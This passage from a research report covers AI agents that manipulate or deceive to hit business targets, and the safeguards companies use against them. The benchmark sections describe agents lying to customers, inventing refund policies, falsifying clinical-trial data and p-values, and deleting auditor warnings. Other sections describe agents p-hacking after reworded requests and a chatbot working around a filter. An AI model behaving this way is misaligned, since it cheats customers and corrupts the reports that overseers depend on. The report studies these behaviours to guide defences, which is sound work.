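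As with personalised messages, a small average effect can hide a strong effect on a few people. A shift of two standard deviations in 2% of users would change the average by only 0.04 standard deviations. Nyhan and colleagues looked for larger effects among people with extreme views, little political knowledge, poor digital skills or an unusually one-sided feed, and found none. Any susceptible group would have to differ in some other way, as the red-loving users did in the chatbot experiment.

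Experiments on individual users cannot measure changes that affect everyone at once. If an algorithm rewards angry posts, people learn to write more of them, and those posts then appear in the chronological feed too. Both the control group and the treatment group see them, so comparing the groups does not reveal this effect. Milli and colleagues point out that this could make the long-term effect of engagement ranking larger than any of these experiments measured.

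Most of the field studies measured political attitudes, which are probably among the hardest things to change. Encouraging a taste for gambling videos, short clips or shopping would more obviously increase the time or sales a recommender is rewarded for, but these experiments did not measure such tastes. None of them compared a one-step recommender with one trained for long-term engagement, although the theory is about the difference between the two. A platform could make that comparison by giving each recommender its own group of users for a year, then moving everyone to the same neutral feed and recording what they choose. If the groups chose differently, the recommenders would have changed what people want. Asking users whether they welcomed the change would help to show whether it had harmed them.

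## Agents that knowingly deceive to meet a business target

A recommender can change people's tastes without containing any statement that is true or false, but a language model that writes to customers often has the facts in its instructions or in a record it has just opened. If it misleads people anyway, that is chosen manipulation. Several research groups have tested whether agents in business roles do this without being told to.

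### Showing that a model knew the truth

A false statement alone is weak evidence that a model knowingly deceived someone, because language models often get facts wrong. The model's written reasoning can help, but it may not reflect how the model reached its answer, as Williams and colleagues cautioned about their trained chatbots.

An investigator could test whether the newspaper's agent was lying when it wrote "Only 12 subscriptions left at this price" without relying on the model's own account of why it wrote the line. She could show the same model the sales record, without mentioning a target, and ask whether the number of subscriptions is limited. If it correctly answers no, she has it write two pages from the record, one with an instruction to raise sign-ups and one with no sales target. If the false line appears only when there is a target, the target is a better explanation than ignorance.

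Other tests make sure the model sees the truth. In *DecepEval*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) have a tool return an error, such as a message that a file does not exist, and check whether the agent still reports a successful download. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), an account of agents running simulated shops, counts a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the text the model could see at that moment, or if the model's reasoning shows that it made the number up on purpose.

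A correct answer to a neutral question shows that a model can work out the truth, but not that the truth influenced its later answer. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* includes a small attempt to find evidence of that influence inside two models. The researchers translated the models' internal activity into words and measured how strongly it favoured "yes" over "no" when a customer was entitled to something. In one of the models, Qwen3.5-27B, this signal separated entitled customers from others before the model replied, and it dropped as the model began a deceptive answer. The researchers call the result exploratory because it rests on 16 short scenarios in which they had told the model to deceive. The simpler tests are still enough to establish chosen manipulation, because they show what information the model had.

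### Denying customers what a company owes them

The same paper introduces KnownLieBench, a set of 112 customer-service cases on topics such as refunds, security deposits and subscription cancellations. Each case has a written rule, taken from a law or a retailer's policy, and a record of one customer's situation. The customer has a valid claim in 64 cases, and the company is right to refuse in the other 48, which test whether the agents and the judge can tell a justified refusal from a false one.

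The agent first answers a neutral question about what the rule entitles the customer to, and only the cases it gets right count towards its score. It then talks to the customer, played by another language model, for up to ten turns and settles the claim. In one version, the agent has a private business reason to prefer the outcome that benefits the company, but its instructions don't mention lying. In another, the instructions tell it to deny the claim and give a false explanation. GPT-5.1 reads each conversation, and a lie counts only if GPT-5.1 can quote the agent's false statement.

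The table shows how often ten of the 18 models lied, averaged over customers who began with low, medium or high trust in the agent.

| Model | Business incentive alone | Instruction to lie |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 0% | 11.5% |
| GLM-5.2 | 0% | 17.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1.6% | 36.8% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 3.6% | 83.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 12.5% | 87.0% |
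| Grok 4.3 | 23.8% | 84.4% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 37.5% | 85.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 53.1% | 86.4% |

Across all 18 models, the average lying rate was about 25% with the incentive alone and 69% with the instruction to lie. The incentive-only rate matters more for emergent manipulation because nobody in that condition asked for a lie. MiniMax-M2.7 lied in most conversations when told to, but rarely for the company's benefit alone. GPT-5.5 never lied in either condition, but with only 64 valid claims, its true rate could still be as high as about 5%.

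Most of the lies were about policy. An agent might tell a customer that the shop doesn't refund opened packages when it has no such rule. Invented policies appeared in at least 82% of the lies in every area except debt collection.

The agents lied about as often to trusting customers as to distrustful ones, but their lies succeeded much more often with trusting customers. Among the 11 models that lied often under the incentive, about 18% of lies succeeded with distrustful customers and 58% with trusting ones. These customers were language models following fixed rules about when to check a claim, so the percentages don't apply to people.

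### Faking the result

An agent under pressure can also mislead the people who check its work. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) introduces ODCV-Bench, a set of 40 scenarios in which an agent uses files and software tools to pursue a numerical target. The agent's instructions state the legal or ethical rules it must follow, but the software that checks its work has loopholes.

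In one scenario, the agent recruits patients for a clinical trial and has to invite at least 50 eligible people a day. The database contains 30 eligible patients and 25 whose lab results are just over the limit. MiniMax-M2.7 decided that the 25 results "might be data entry errors", although nothing suggested this, and overwrote them with lower numbers so that everyone qualified.

Every scenario comes in two versions with the same files and tools. One orders the agent to reach the target, with wording such as "We must ensure that the analysis shows statistical significance". The other only mentions what reaching it would bring, such as a good chance that a journal will accept the paper. Four language models scored each run from 0 to 5, and a run counted as a violation if the median score was 3 or more. Each model that broke the rules also judged its own runs afterwards. The table covers the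 12 models in the current version of the study.

| Model | Violations, target offered | Violations, target ordered | Share of its violations the model later judged unethical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0% | 0% | No violations |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 15.8% | 16.7% | 66.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 25.0% | 17.5% | 82.4% |
| GLM-5.1 | 27.5% | 22.5% | 95.0% |
| Qwen3.6-Max-Preview | 27.5% | 30.0% | 95.7% |
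| gpt-oss-20b | 22.5% | 35.0% | 60.9% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 30.0% | 37.5% | 85.2% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 30.8% | 41.0% | 67.9% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 27.5% | 45.0% | 89.7% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 42.5% | 45.0% | 71.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 45.0% | 42.5% | 88.6% |
| Grok 4.20 | 56.4% | 69.2% | 93.9% |

Ordering the agent to reach the target made little difference. The average violation rate across the 12 models was 29% when the target was only offered and 33% when it was an order, so wording a sales target gently probably doesn't give an operator much protection. Other details of the setting mattered more. In two scenarios with nearly the same statistical task, models manipulated the data in 66.7% of runs when preparing a journal submission but in 4.5% when preparing a grant renewal.

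The models later condemned 247 of their 298 violations (83%), so it is hard to argue that they didn't understand the rules. But asking a model to judge a finished run draws its attention to ethics in a way that the original task didn't, so it may recognise a violation afterwards that it hadn't considered while working. The neutral question in KnownLieBench is better evidence on this point because the model answers it before the conversation starts.

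Few of these scenarios involve selling, and nearly half are about healthcare or drug trials, but the agents' methods would still work in an experiment loop. Some agents deleted warnings meant for auditors, and others entered a favourable *p*-value after an experiment failed. An agent that analyses its own A/B tests could falsify a guardrail metric in the same way, and the operator would then approve a harmful page.

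### Whether the tests force the choice

One could object that these scenarios leave the agent no good option. The clinical trial has only 30 eligible patients, so the agent cannot honestly send 50 invitations. A model that cheats in this position may behave well in an ordinary job, where it can usually reach its target honestly.

The objection has force against ODCV-Bench, although the agent there can always report that it missed the target. It is weaker against KnownLieBench, where the agent is free to pay the refund. Paying costs the company some money but doesn't make the task impossible.

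DecepEval addresses the objection more directly. Xu and colleagues wrote two versions of each of 1,532 tasks, with the same facts, tools and requirements, and checked that both versions allowed the agent to act honestly. The neutral version contains only the routine task, while the other adds a reason to deceive, such as a reward, a threat, weak checking or a conflicting demand. The table gives the average results for nine models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

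| Kind of task | Deception, neutral version | Deception, with a reason to deceive |
|---|---|---|
| Using tools and reporting the results | 9.8% | 51.3% |
| Writing and testing code | 9.7% | 37.3% |
| Long projects with changing facts | 31.3% | 87.0% |

The two versions differ only in the added reason to deceive, so that reason must account for most of the deception. A model that rarely deceived in the neutral version could still deceive often in the other. Grok 4.5, for example, deceived in 3.1% of the neutral long projects and 99.6% of those with a reason to deceive. GPT-5.6 Sol had the lowest average deception rate when a reason was present, but it still deceived in 32% to 48% of tasks, depending on the kind of task.

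These rates are much higher than KnownLieBench's, probably in part because DecepEval defines deception more broadly, to include leaving out unfavourable evidence and exploiting weak software tests. The judge, Claude Fable 5, agreed with human reviewers on 97 of 100 sampled cases. Most of the disagreements were about implied concealment, which the judge identified more readily than the reviewers did.

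In the tool tasks, rewards produced more deception than any other single reason in eight of the nine models. Xu and colleagues then combined several reasons for Claude Opus 5, expecting more deception, but found less. Its deception rate fell from 58.7% of tasks with one reason to 19.3% with all four, while its refusal rate rose from 24.2% to 57.0%. With all four, its refusals often included a safety warning. The heavy pressure seems to have made the model more likely to treat the request as suspect. An ordinary request to raise sign-ups would not have that effect.

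The objection is partly right. In all three benchmarks, deception gives the agent a benefit it can't get honestly. An agent improving a sales page can usually try a clearer headline or a faster checkout instead of lying. The rates above therefore probably overstate how often such an agent would deceive while honest improvements are still easy to find. They may be more accurate for a page that people have already spent years improving.

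### Agents that run a shop

An agent that runs a shop has many honest ways to make money. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, each model starts with $500 and runs a simulated vending machine business for a year. It finds suppliers, negotiates by email, sets prices and handles complaints. Its score is the money in its bank account at the end.

In its September 2026 results, Andon Labs compares three new models with earlier ones. The description of Claude Opus 5's conduct below comes from TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*.

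| Model | Average final balance | Reported conduct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | Never lied |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Lied to suppliers, sold stock it had promised to withdraw |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Made up supplier bids, ignored complaints that called for refunds |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Lied to suppliers and rivals, refused most refunds |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Lied to suppliers, refused refunds |

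The lies to suppliers are clear cases of knowing deception. Claude Opus 5.5 once multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and told a new supplier that the results were its previous distributor's prices. In another run, it was paying $1.35 for a soda but told a competing supplier that it paid $1.00, and the competitor matched the invented price.

The treatment of customers is harder to classify. A customer who is refused a refund has lost money, but knows it. Refusing becomes manipulation only if the agent gives a false reason or leads the customer to think no refund is possible, as the agents in KnownLieBench did. The agents at least knew that refusing was profitable. According to Claude World, Claude Opus 4.6 listed "Refund Avoidance" among its successful strategies at the end of its year because it had "saved hundreds of dollars".

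The most profitable model was also the one that never lied, so success did not require dishonesty. However, *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* reports no deceptive behaviour by Claude Opus 4.8, which earned much less than earlier Claude models. It paid suppliers about twice as much as Opus 4.7 did, perhaps partly because it bargained honestly. But it also fell for fraudulent wholesalers and often left its machine mostly empty, which had nothing to do with refusing to lie.

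Real shops have produced less evidence. Anthropic, which makes Claude, had an agent called Claudius run a small shop, and in a second phase gave it better tools, including software for tracking customers and orders. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) describes agents that choose the stock and prices for seven physical vending machines in the offices of AI companies and similar businesses.

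In the best-known of these trials, customers manipulated the agent. PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026) recounts how journalists at *The Wall Street Journal* talked it into giving away its whole inventory, including a PlayStation 5 and a live fish. Andon Labs has since opened a shop in San Francisco, which Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) describes as losing money and having no customers. A shop like that can't show how an agent that had learned to make a profit would treat thousands of ordinary buyers.

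### Models that almost never deceive

Some models are almost perfectly honest on a particular test. Claude Opus 4.7 committed no violations in 80 runs of ODCV-Bench, GPT-5.5 told no lies in KnownLieBench, and GPT-6 Astra told none in its simulated shop. Giving a capable model a business target therefore does not always lead to high rates of deception.

The same models can behave much worse in other tests. GPT-5.5 broke the rules in 21% of its ODCV-Bench runs. Claude Opus 4.7 told suppliers about competing offers that didn't exist, according to Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*. Claude Sonnet 5 lied to 1.6% of KnownLieBench's customers when it had only an incentive, but deceived in 36% to 79% of the DecepEval tasks that gave it a reason to. Companies may have trained their models to be honest with customers and paid less attention to suppliers, auditors and progress reports. But the scenarios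 differ in so many other ways that no one can tell from these results alone whether that explains the gap.

Newer versions of a model are not reliably more honest. Li and colleagues compared nine of the models they tested with earlier versions on the same scenarios. The violation rate rose from 40.0% to 62.8% between two versions of Grok and from 6.3% to 21.2% between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.5, and both increases were too large to be explained by chance. In the vending simulation, Claude Opus 4.8 was honest, while Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 were not. GPT-6 Sol was the first GPT model that Andon Labs had seen lie to suppliers. An operator who replaces a tested model with its successor would need to test the new model too, preferably on tasks close to the agent's real work.

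### Whether the deception works on people

The customers and suppliers in these tests were simulated, so the results don't show whether people would believe the agents. Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, with 233 participants and GPT-4o. Some participants considered a purchase, such as a fitness tracker, and others an emotional problem, such as a quarrel with a friend. Each scenario offered one good option and three harmful ones. For purchases, the harmful options were a product that probably didn't exist, one that was over budget and one with a costly subscription.

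Participants rated the options, chatted with an assistant for at least ten turns and then rated the options again. A neutral assistant tried to help the participants. A manipulative one secretly earned 100 points for steering them to a particular harmful option, 50 for another harmful option and nothing for the good one.

The manipulative assistant moved people to a harmful choice in about 62% of the purchase decisions. The rate for the neutral assistant was 35.8% according to the paper's abstract and 28.3% according to its results section, a large gap either way. In the emotional scenarios, the rates were 42.3% for the manipulative assistant and 12.8% for the neutral one. About 87% of the people who discussed purchases with the manipulative assistant found it helpful, and 13% mentioned signs of an ulterior motive.

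Giving the assistant a list of psychological tactics made little difference. Sabour and colleagues conclude that a hidden goal is enough, but the assistant without the list also had the participant's personality scores and instructions to consider the associated weaknesses. Participants were choosing for an imaginary person and spent no money. The neutral assistant actively guided people to the good option, so the gap between it and the assistants with a hidden goal includes the benefit of that guidance as well as the harm from manipulation.

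A much larger study, *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, by Canfer Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind, involved 10,101 people in the US, the UK and India. Participants discussed a public policy, an investment or a food supplement with Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal of persuading them to take one side. In one condition, the researchers told it to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear, guilt or false urgency. In another, they gave it the same kind of goal but told it not to deceive or make things up. A control group read cards that favoured one side. Afterwards, participants could act on their views, for example by donating or investing part of a bonus.

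In the policy conversations, Akbulut and colleagues found manipulative tactics in 30.3% of the model's replies when it was instructed to use them and in 8.8% when it was given only the goal. Both versions changed people's minds about policy more often than the cards did, and led more people to invest part of their bonus, with no clear difference between the two versions on either measure. The version instructed to manipulate had a larger effect on some other measures, such as reversing people's preferences about supplements.

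The number of manipulative phrases a model uses does not reliably predict how much it will influence people. Some tactics may backfire. Participants were less likely to end up agreeing with the model when it appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to agree when it disparaged other groups or cast doubt on the participants' surroundings. These are only correlations, and the model may have turned to guilt because a participant was already resisting. The pattern resembles the companion-app experiments, where the cruder goodbye messages put people off but the milder hook did not.

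## Safeguards inside the experiment

A company that runs an experiment loop is in the best position to stop a manipulative variant, because it can inspect every variant, see every result and set the rules for which variants to keep. Outside investigators mostly have to detect manipulation from what the public sees. But most of the company's controls exist to catch ordinary mistakes, such as a change that slows the page down, and they catch some kinds of manipulation much better than others.

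### Penalties for guardrail losses

A guardrail metric can count against a variant or block it outright. *A/B Agent* does the first. After each live test, it scores the strategy with the formula

*U* = Σ *w*ⱼ*ρ*ⱼΔ*y*ⱼ − λ Σ *w*ₖ max(0, −*ρ*ₖΔ*y*ₖ).

The first sum covers the core metrics, such as sales, and the second covers the guardrails. Δ*y* is the measured change in a metric, *w* is the metric's importance, and *ρ*, between 0 and 1, is the agent's confidence in the measurement. The constant λ sets how heavily guardrail losses count. A guardrail that improves adds nothing to the score.

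Suppose the newspaper's agent uses this formula with reader satisfaction as its only guardrail and gives both metrics a weight of 1. It tests both the false stock warning and a clearer description of the newspaper.

| Variant | Sign-ups | Satisfaction | Score, λ = 2 | Score, λ = 3 | Score, λ = 3 and half confidence in satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clearer description | +5% | 0% | 5 | 5 | 5 |
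| False stock warning | +15% | −4% | 7 | 3 | 9 |

With λ = 2, the warning wins because the extra sign-ups outweigh the loss of satisfaction. Raising λ to 3 reverses the result. But satisfaction scores often come from a small survey, so the agent's estimate of the fall in satisfaction may be less certain than its estimate of the rise in sign-ups. The formula counts a poorly measured harm as smaller, so if the agent sets ρ at 0.5 for satisfaction, the penalty halves and the warning wins again.

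In A/B Agent's live tests, the second strategy made a similar trade-off. It raised sales by 2.566%, while the estimates for all four guardrails fell, by a combined 1.37 percentage points. With equal weights and full confidence in every figure, that strategy would score above zero for any λ below about 1.9. Each of the four falls could have been due to chance, and the final strategy reversed them, so the penalty may have pushed the agent in the right direction. A/B Agent also treats guardrails as strict limits when it screens proposals before launch, but at that stage it can only predict their effects.

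### Vetoes

Under a veto, the company drops any variant that worsens a guardrail metric too much, however well it sells. *AgentX* applies the veto only to severe damage and refers moderate cases to a person, so a variant that lowers satisfaction by 4% might still be approved because it raises sign-ups by 15%. It also checks each experiment mainly against the guardrails of its own part of the business, plus a few shared ones, so a variant could pass despite causing harm that only another department measures.

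*Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* (Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg, 2024) describes a stricter rule at Spotify. Every guardrail has to pass a non-inferiority test, meaning the data must rule out a fall larger than a margin set beforehand. An ordinary test for harm is easier to pass, because a variant fails only if the data show that it did damage.

The two rules can lead to opposite decisions for rare events such as refunds. Suppose 12 of the 10,000 visitors who saw the newspaper's honest page later ask for a refund, and 20 of the 10,000 who saw the stock warning do. The difference of eight has a standard error of nearly six, so it could be due to chance, and the warning would pass an ordinary test. But if the newspaper's margin is five extra refunds per 10,000 visitors, the warning fails the non-inferiority test, because the data are consistent with as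 many as 17 extra.

This protection requires many visitors. With 10,000 visitors per page, a variant that caused no extra refunds would still fail about three times in four. It would need about 59,000 visitors per page to have an 80% chance of passing. Adding guardrails makes harmless changes even less likely to pass. A harmless change with an 80% chance of passing each of four independent tests has only a 41% chance of passing all four. Schultzberg and colleagues therefore require more statistical power from each test when a decision depends on several, which usually means more users or a longer experiment.

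A penalty or a veto can only work against harms that the company measures. OpenAI wasn't measuring sycophancy when it released the flattering version of GPT-4o, so no threshold would have stopped the release.

Measuring complaints and mood mostly catches crude tactics. In *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns*, Strahilevitz (2022) gives further figures from the identity-theft protection experiments he ran with Luguri. Of the people who saw the plain offer, 5.7% expressed anger, compared with 6.1% for the mild dark patterns and 12.8% for the aggressive ones. About 260 people per version would usually be enough to detect the aggressive version's rise in anger. Detecting the mild version's smaller rise would take about 57,000 per version, even though the mild version more than doubled acceptance.

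In the second experiment, some participants saw the price only in small grey print, and others read that just three trial memberships were left. Both groups were in a better mood than people who saw the plain offer, so a guardrail based on mood would have allowed both designs.

### Long-run holdouts

Some manipulation stops working when people see through it. A company can look for this with a long-run holdout, in which one group of users stays on the old version for months while others get the new one. Suppose the newspaper's stock warning raises sign-ups by 15% at first, but readers gradually learn to distrust the page, so that the effect after *t* months is

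15 − 20(1 − e^(−*t*/2)) percent.

After two weeks, the warning still raises sign-ups by about 11%. The effect reaches zero after 2.8 months and then turns negative. But for nearly eight months, the early gains keep total sign-ups higher than they would be without the warning. The newspaper would keep the warning after a two-week test, and even after a six-month test if it looked only at the total.

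Google has measured slow changes of this kind among people who see its search ads. Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015), in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, found that running a test longer was not enough, because seasonal changes and other updates could hide a gradual effect. They therefore added a "post-period" in which both groups saw the same ads, so any difference in clicking then had to come from what the groups had seen before.

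The post-period gives no results until the treatment ends. To track the change during the treatment, Google also showed the new version to a second group, which it picked again each day from people who normally saw the old one. Each day, both groups saw the same kind of ads, but only the original group had grown used to them.

*Focus on the Long-Term*, a research paper by Hohnhold and colleagues, found that people became more or less willing to click on ads depending on the quality of the ads they had previously seen or clicked on. A short experiment might have favoured more ads, but Google cut advertising on its mobile search pages by about half over two years, which the researchers say benefited both users and the business.

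The newspaper could copy the post-period by showing everyone the honest page after three months of stock warnings. If readers who had seen the warnings then subscribed less often than readers who had not, the warnings would have reduced their trust in the newspaper. This comparison would leave out readers who believed the warning and subscribed, since they no longer need the sign-up page. The newspaper would have to track their refunds and cancellations.

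Google's long studies usually lasted about three months, in which an agent working at A/B Agent's pace would complete more than 50 rounds of experiments. Google used its past studies to predict long-term effects from short tests, but Hohnhold and colleagues found changes to the user interface much harder to model than changes to the ads. The newspaper therefore could not count on predicting the long-term effects of page designs this way. It could instead keep a small share of readers on January's page all year and compare them with everyone else. That might reveal the combined harm of many changes, but not which change caused it.

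A company can also misread a holdout by comparing the wrong people. In the European newspaper experiment, Miller and colleagues found that, among readers who took the trial offer, the share who later paid for at least a month was 1,200% higher under auto-renewal. Yet auto-renewal reduced the total number of subscribers, because fewer readers accepted the trial and those who declined it were far less likely to buy a different subscription than those who declined the auto-cancel trial. An agent that measured retention only among people who took the trial would wrongly conclude that auto-renewal increased subscriptions, so the comparison should include everyone who saw either offer.

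### Results for separate groups

Averages can hide harm to a minority, so a company can calculate the results separately for groups such as older users or new customers. In the second identity-theft experiment, education made a large difference.

| Education | Accepted the plain offer | Accepted an offer with dark patterns |
|---|---|---|
| No more than high school | 7.2% | 17.8% |
| Some college | 16.3% | 22.2% |
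| Bachelor's degree or higher | 17.8% | 22.0% |

The dark patterns raised acceptance by 10.6 percentage points in the least educated group and by 4.2 points among graduates. When an honest improvement works much better on one group, the reason is usually innocent, such as a student discount. But the least educated people were the least interested in the plain offer, so a large rise among them would give a company good reason to review the page.

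AgentX already reports some results by age. When it first boosted videos that people shared or replayed, average use per device fell by 0.032% among people aged 18 to 30, and AgentX flagged the drop as a warning sign. But it was checking for lost usage, so it would not have flagged a problem if young people had started watching more than they wanted to.

Subgroup analysis works only if the company has recorded the trait that makes people susceptible. Few companies know which of their customers are lonely or anxious about money. Searching many groups also produces false alarms. If 20 independent groups each have a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 64%. A stricter threshold reduces false alarms but makes real harm to a small group harder to detect.

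When a contextual bandit chooses the messages, the company can use the bandit's choices to define the group, without knowing in advance what its members have in common. The newspaper could show the ordinary page to a random tenth of the readers the bandit picks for an urgent message. If the readers who get the urgent message subscribe far more often than that tenth and later ask for more refunds, the bandit may have found people who are easy to pressure.

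### Measures of regret

Refunds, unused purchases and later surveys can reveal whether people are glad of what they did. Each works for a different kind of manipulation.

Asking customers what they agreed to can expose a confusing question. The offer asked some of Strahilevitz's participants whether they would "prefer not to decline" the free plan, and 33.4% said yes, which signed them up. Only half of those people then said they had accepted the plan. A company could detect this confusion by asking customers one extra question on the same day. That question would not reveal a false stock warning, because customers who believed the warning know they subscribed. To find false beliefs, the newspaper would have to ask new subscribers why they signed up that day and compare their answers with the facts.

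Surveys that ask people to predict their own behavior are less useful. In the same experiment, 73.7% of respondents said they would be at least somewhat likely to cancel after the free month. Strahilevitz thinks this figure greatly overstates how many would. A company that relied on such answers could wrongly conclude that its customers could protect themselves.

Usage data quickly showed that the newspaper subscriptions were unwanted. In the two weeks after the trial, readers who stayed subscribed under auto-renewal visited 62% fewer pages than those who had chosen to renew. Miller and colleagues could see this long before auto-renewal fell behind on subscription numbers. Low usage is a good sign of regret when people pay for something they have forgotten about or could not cancel. For a feed or a companion chatbot, heavy usage may be the problem, and the "one more thing" reply that kept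 people from leaving a chat would look like a success on this measure.

Refunds can reveal false claims that customers discover for themselves, but not those that nobody checks. A company may also suppress refunds without meaning to. The simulated shopkeepers that ignored complaints to save money would have reported few refunds. Counting refund requests is safer than counting refunds paid, but an agent that controls the help pages could reduce requests by making the form harder to find. The agent being tested should therefore have no control over how customers complain or cancel.

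### Fixing the criteria in advance

Even well-chosen metrics offer little protection if an agent can reinterpret them after the test. It could leave out the days when most refunds arrived or switch to a metric on which the variant did better. In November 2026, Daley and colleagues described how Meta tries to prevent this in its ABTest Agent, which helps staff fetch and interpret experiment results.

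The language model decides which analyses to run and in what order, but fixed code calculates every number the model reports. The system lets staff share a formal report only if every required section is complete and every table and figure traces back to the code's output. This should prevent the simplest kind of fraud, in which an agent types in a favourable *p*-value after a failed experiment. The model can still choose a misleading analysis, which the code will then carry out correctly.

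In several sessions, the agent recommended p-hacking, which means trying different analyses until one looks statistically significant. For example, it suggested removing days with unfavourable results. Some experimenters encouraged this. One asked whether there was "any 7-day period" in which the treatment was significant, and another wanted "valid reasons" for dropping a particular date. Daley and colleagues compare the agent's behaviour to sycophancy. They also cite work by Asher and others, in which coding agents that had refused such requests p-hacked once the requests were reworded.

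An agent makes this problem worse because it can run each new analysis in seconds, while an analyst working by hand might give up after three or four. If a variant has no effect and each of 20 independent analyses has a 5% chance of a false positive, there is a 64% chance that at least one will look like a success.

Meta now audits completed sessions for searches across many metrics or time windows, data exclusions added after someone has seen the results, and tests that continue past their planned end. Staff can search freely when looking for a bug, but they are supposed to base a launch decision on the metrics, success criteria and duration they fixed before the experiment. Daley and colleagues give no figures for how often the agent recommended p-hacking or how much of it the audits catch.

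Fixing the criteria in advance helps against manipulation because the agent can't change them later. If the newspaper commits to a limit on refunds over 60 days, the agent can't shorten the period to two weeks when refunds start to arrive. But a misleading page can still meet criteria that the company set in advance and applied honestly. The false stock warning did raise sign-ups, so if the newspaper had promised to keep any page that significantly raised sign-ups over two weeks, it would have kept the warning, and a repeat test would probably have supported the decision. Better statistics remove pages that won by chance, but they don't remove deceptive pages that have real effects.

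### Limits on what the agent may change

A company can also stop some variants from reaching the public. AgentX may change only parameters on an approved list. It starts each change on limited traffic, monitors it for a minimum period and halts if the system becomes unstable. Of the 268 ideas that its review rejected, 7.5% (about 20) broke a hard constraint, used an unlisted parameter or went beyond what the agent can do. These limits mainly protect Kuaishou's servers and its other experiments. A misleading sentence would not trigger the halt because it would not make the system unstable.

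Similar limits could protect customers. For a claim like "Only 12 subscriptions left", the newspaper could give the agent a field that ordinary software fills from the sales records and leaves blank when there is no limit. The agent would decide where the number goes but could not make it up. This works whether or not the agent knows the true number, so it stops invented figures in both selected and chosen manipulation. The newspaper could supply prices, deadlines and customer ratings in the same way.

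It would not help with a number that is accurate but misleading, such as a batch of 12 subscriptions that the newspaper renews every morning. Nor would it stop the agent from writing "selling fast" or making the cancel link hard to find. The newspaper could ban those too, along with countdown timers and pre-ticked boxes, but each ban covers only the tactics that somebody thought to name. In an earlier experiment, when a filter stopped the booking chatbot from inventing confirmations, the chatbot learned to talk users out of booking. A loop that still earns more from pressure than from clarity could find a similar way around the bans.

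How a company enforces a limit also affects how well the limit works. Meta's ABTest Agent loads written instructions only when they seem relevant to the task. Daley and colleagues warn that the agent won't follow an instruction it fails to load, and that no error will appear. A ban on false deadlines could fail this way if it exists only as a written instruction, while a check in the publishing software would apply to every page.

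Agents that revise their own instructions need a further limit. AgentX accepts a revision only if it scores better than the old version and a safety check confirms that it preserves the agent's tool boundaries and the requirements for human review. Without the safety check, a process that selected instructions by sales could gradually remove the rules that reduce sales.

### Human approval

A person who reads each proposal can object to something that no metric or rule anticipated. How much this helps depends on how many proposals there are. In the earlier example, 5% of proposals were manipulative and any manipulative variant beat every honest one, so 20 proposals gave a 64% chance of a manipulative winner. If a reviewer catches a share *c* of the manipulative proposals before the test, the chance that one gets through and wins is

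1 − (1 − 0.05(1 − *c*))^*n*.

| Share of manipulative proposals caught | 20 proposals | 100 proposals |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64% | 99.4% |
| 50% | 40% | 92% |
| 90% | 9.5% | 39% |
| 99% | 1.0% | 4.9% |

A reviewer who catches 90% of manipulative proposals greatly reduces the chance of a manipulative winner when there are 20 proposals, to 9.5%, but with 100 proposals the chance is still 39%. The reviewer would have to catch 98% to bring it back to 9.5%. More proposals also take longer to review. AgentX's three copies together produced about 125 ideas a week, and reading each one for ten minutes would take about 21 hours.

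The newspaper could save time by testing all 100 proposals and having the reviewer check only the winner. If it keeps the existing page whenever the winner fails review, the same reviewer would let a manipulative page through only about 10% of the time. However, some visitors would see manipulative pages during the test, and about nine rounds in ten would end without a new page. Moving on to the runner-up after each rejection would bring the chance of approving a manipulative page back up to 39%, because the reviewer could wrongly approve any of the manipulative pages near the top.

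These figures assume that the reviewer's mistakes are random, but real reviewers probably tend to miss the same kinds of manipulation each time. An agent that remembers which proposals people approved could propose more of the kind they miss, even if it doesn't recognise them as manipulative. If the reviewer's catch rate fell to 50%, 100 proposals would almost always include at least one manipulative proposal that the reviewer missed.

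A catch rate of 90% may also be too optimistic. Only four of the 20 people who built shoe-shop pages with ChatGPT objected to the results on moral grounds. Nobody had asked them to look for manipulation, so a trained reviewer with a checklist should do better. But the reviewer would still need the sales records to know that a stock warning is false, and would need to see examples of the feeds a new ranking formula produces to judge the formula.

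People also have to be willing to act on their doubts. According to Willison (2025), the biggest mistake in the GPT-4o episode was OpenAI's decision to follow automated evaluations and A/B tests over the judgment of its expert testers. People chose the winning versions at StubHub and, according to the FTC, at Credit Karma. Approval adds little protection when the approver's success depends on the target metric. A reviewer has less reason to let a profitable deception through if they answer to the customer service or legal department and can reject a winning page without permission from the team that tested it.

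## Outside inspection and the law

A company's reviewer can check a variant against sales records and test results. A regulator, researcher or customer usually sees only the finished page or chat, without the goal behind it. What they can prove from that affects which laws they can enforce, because some laws require proof of intent.

### Spotting a hidden goal in a chat

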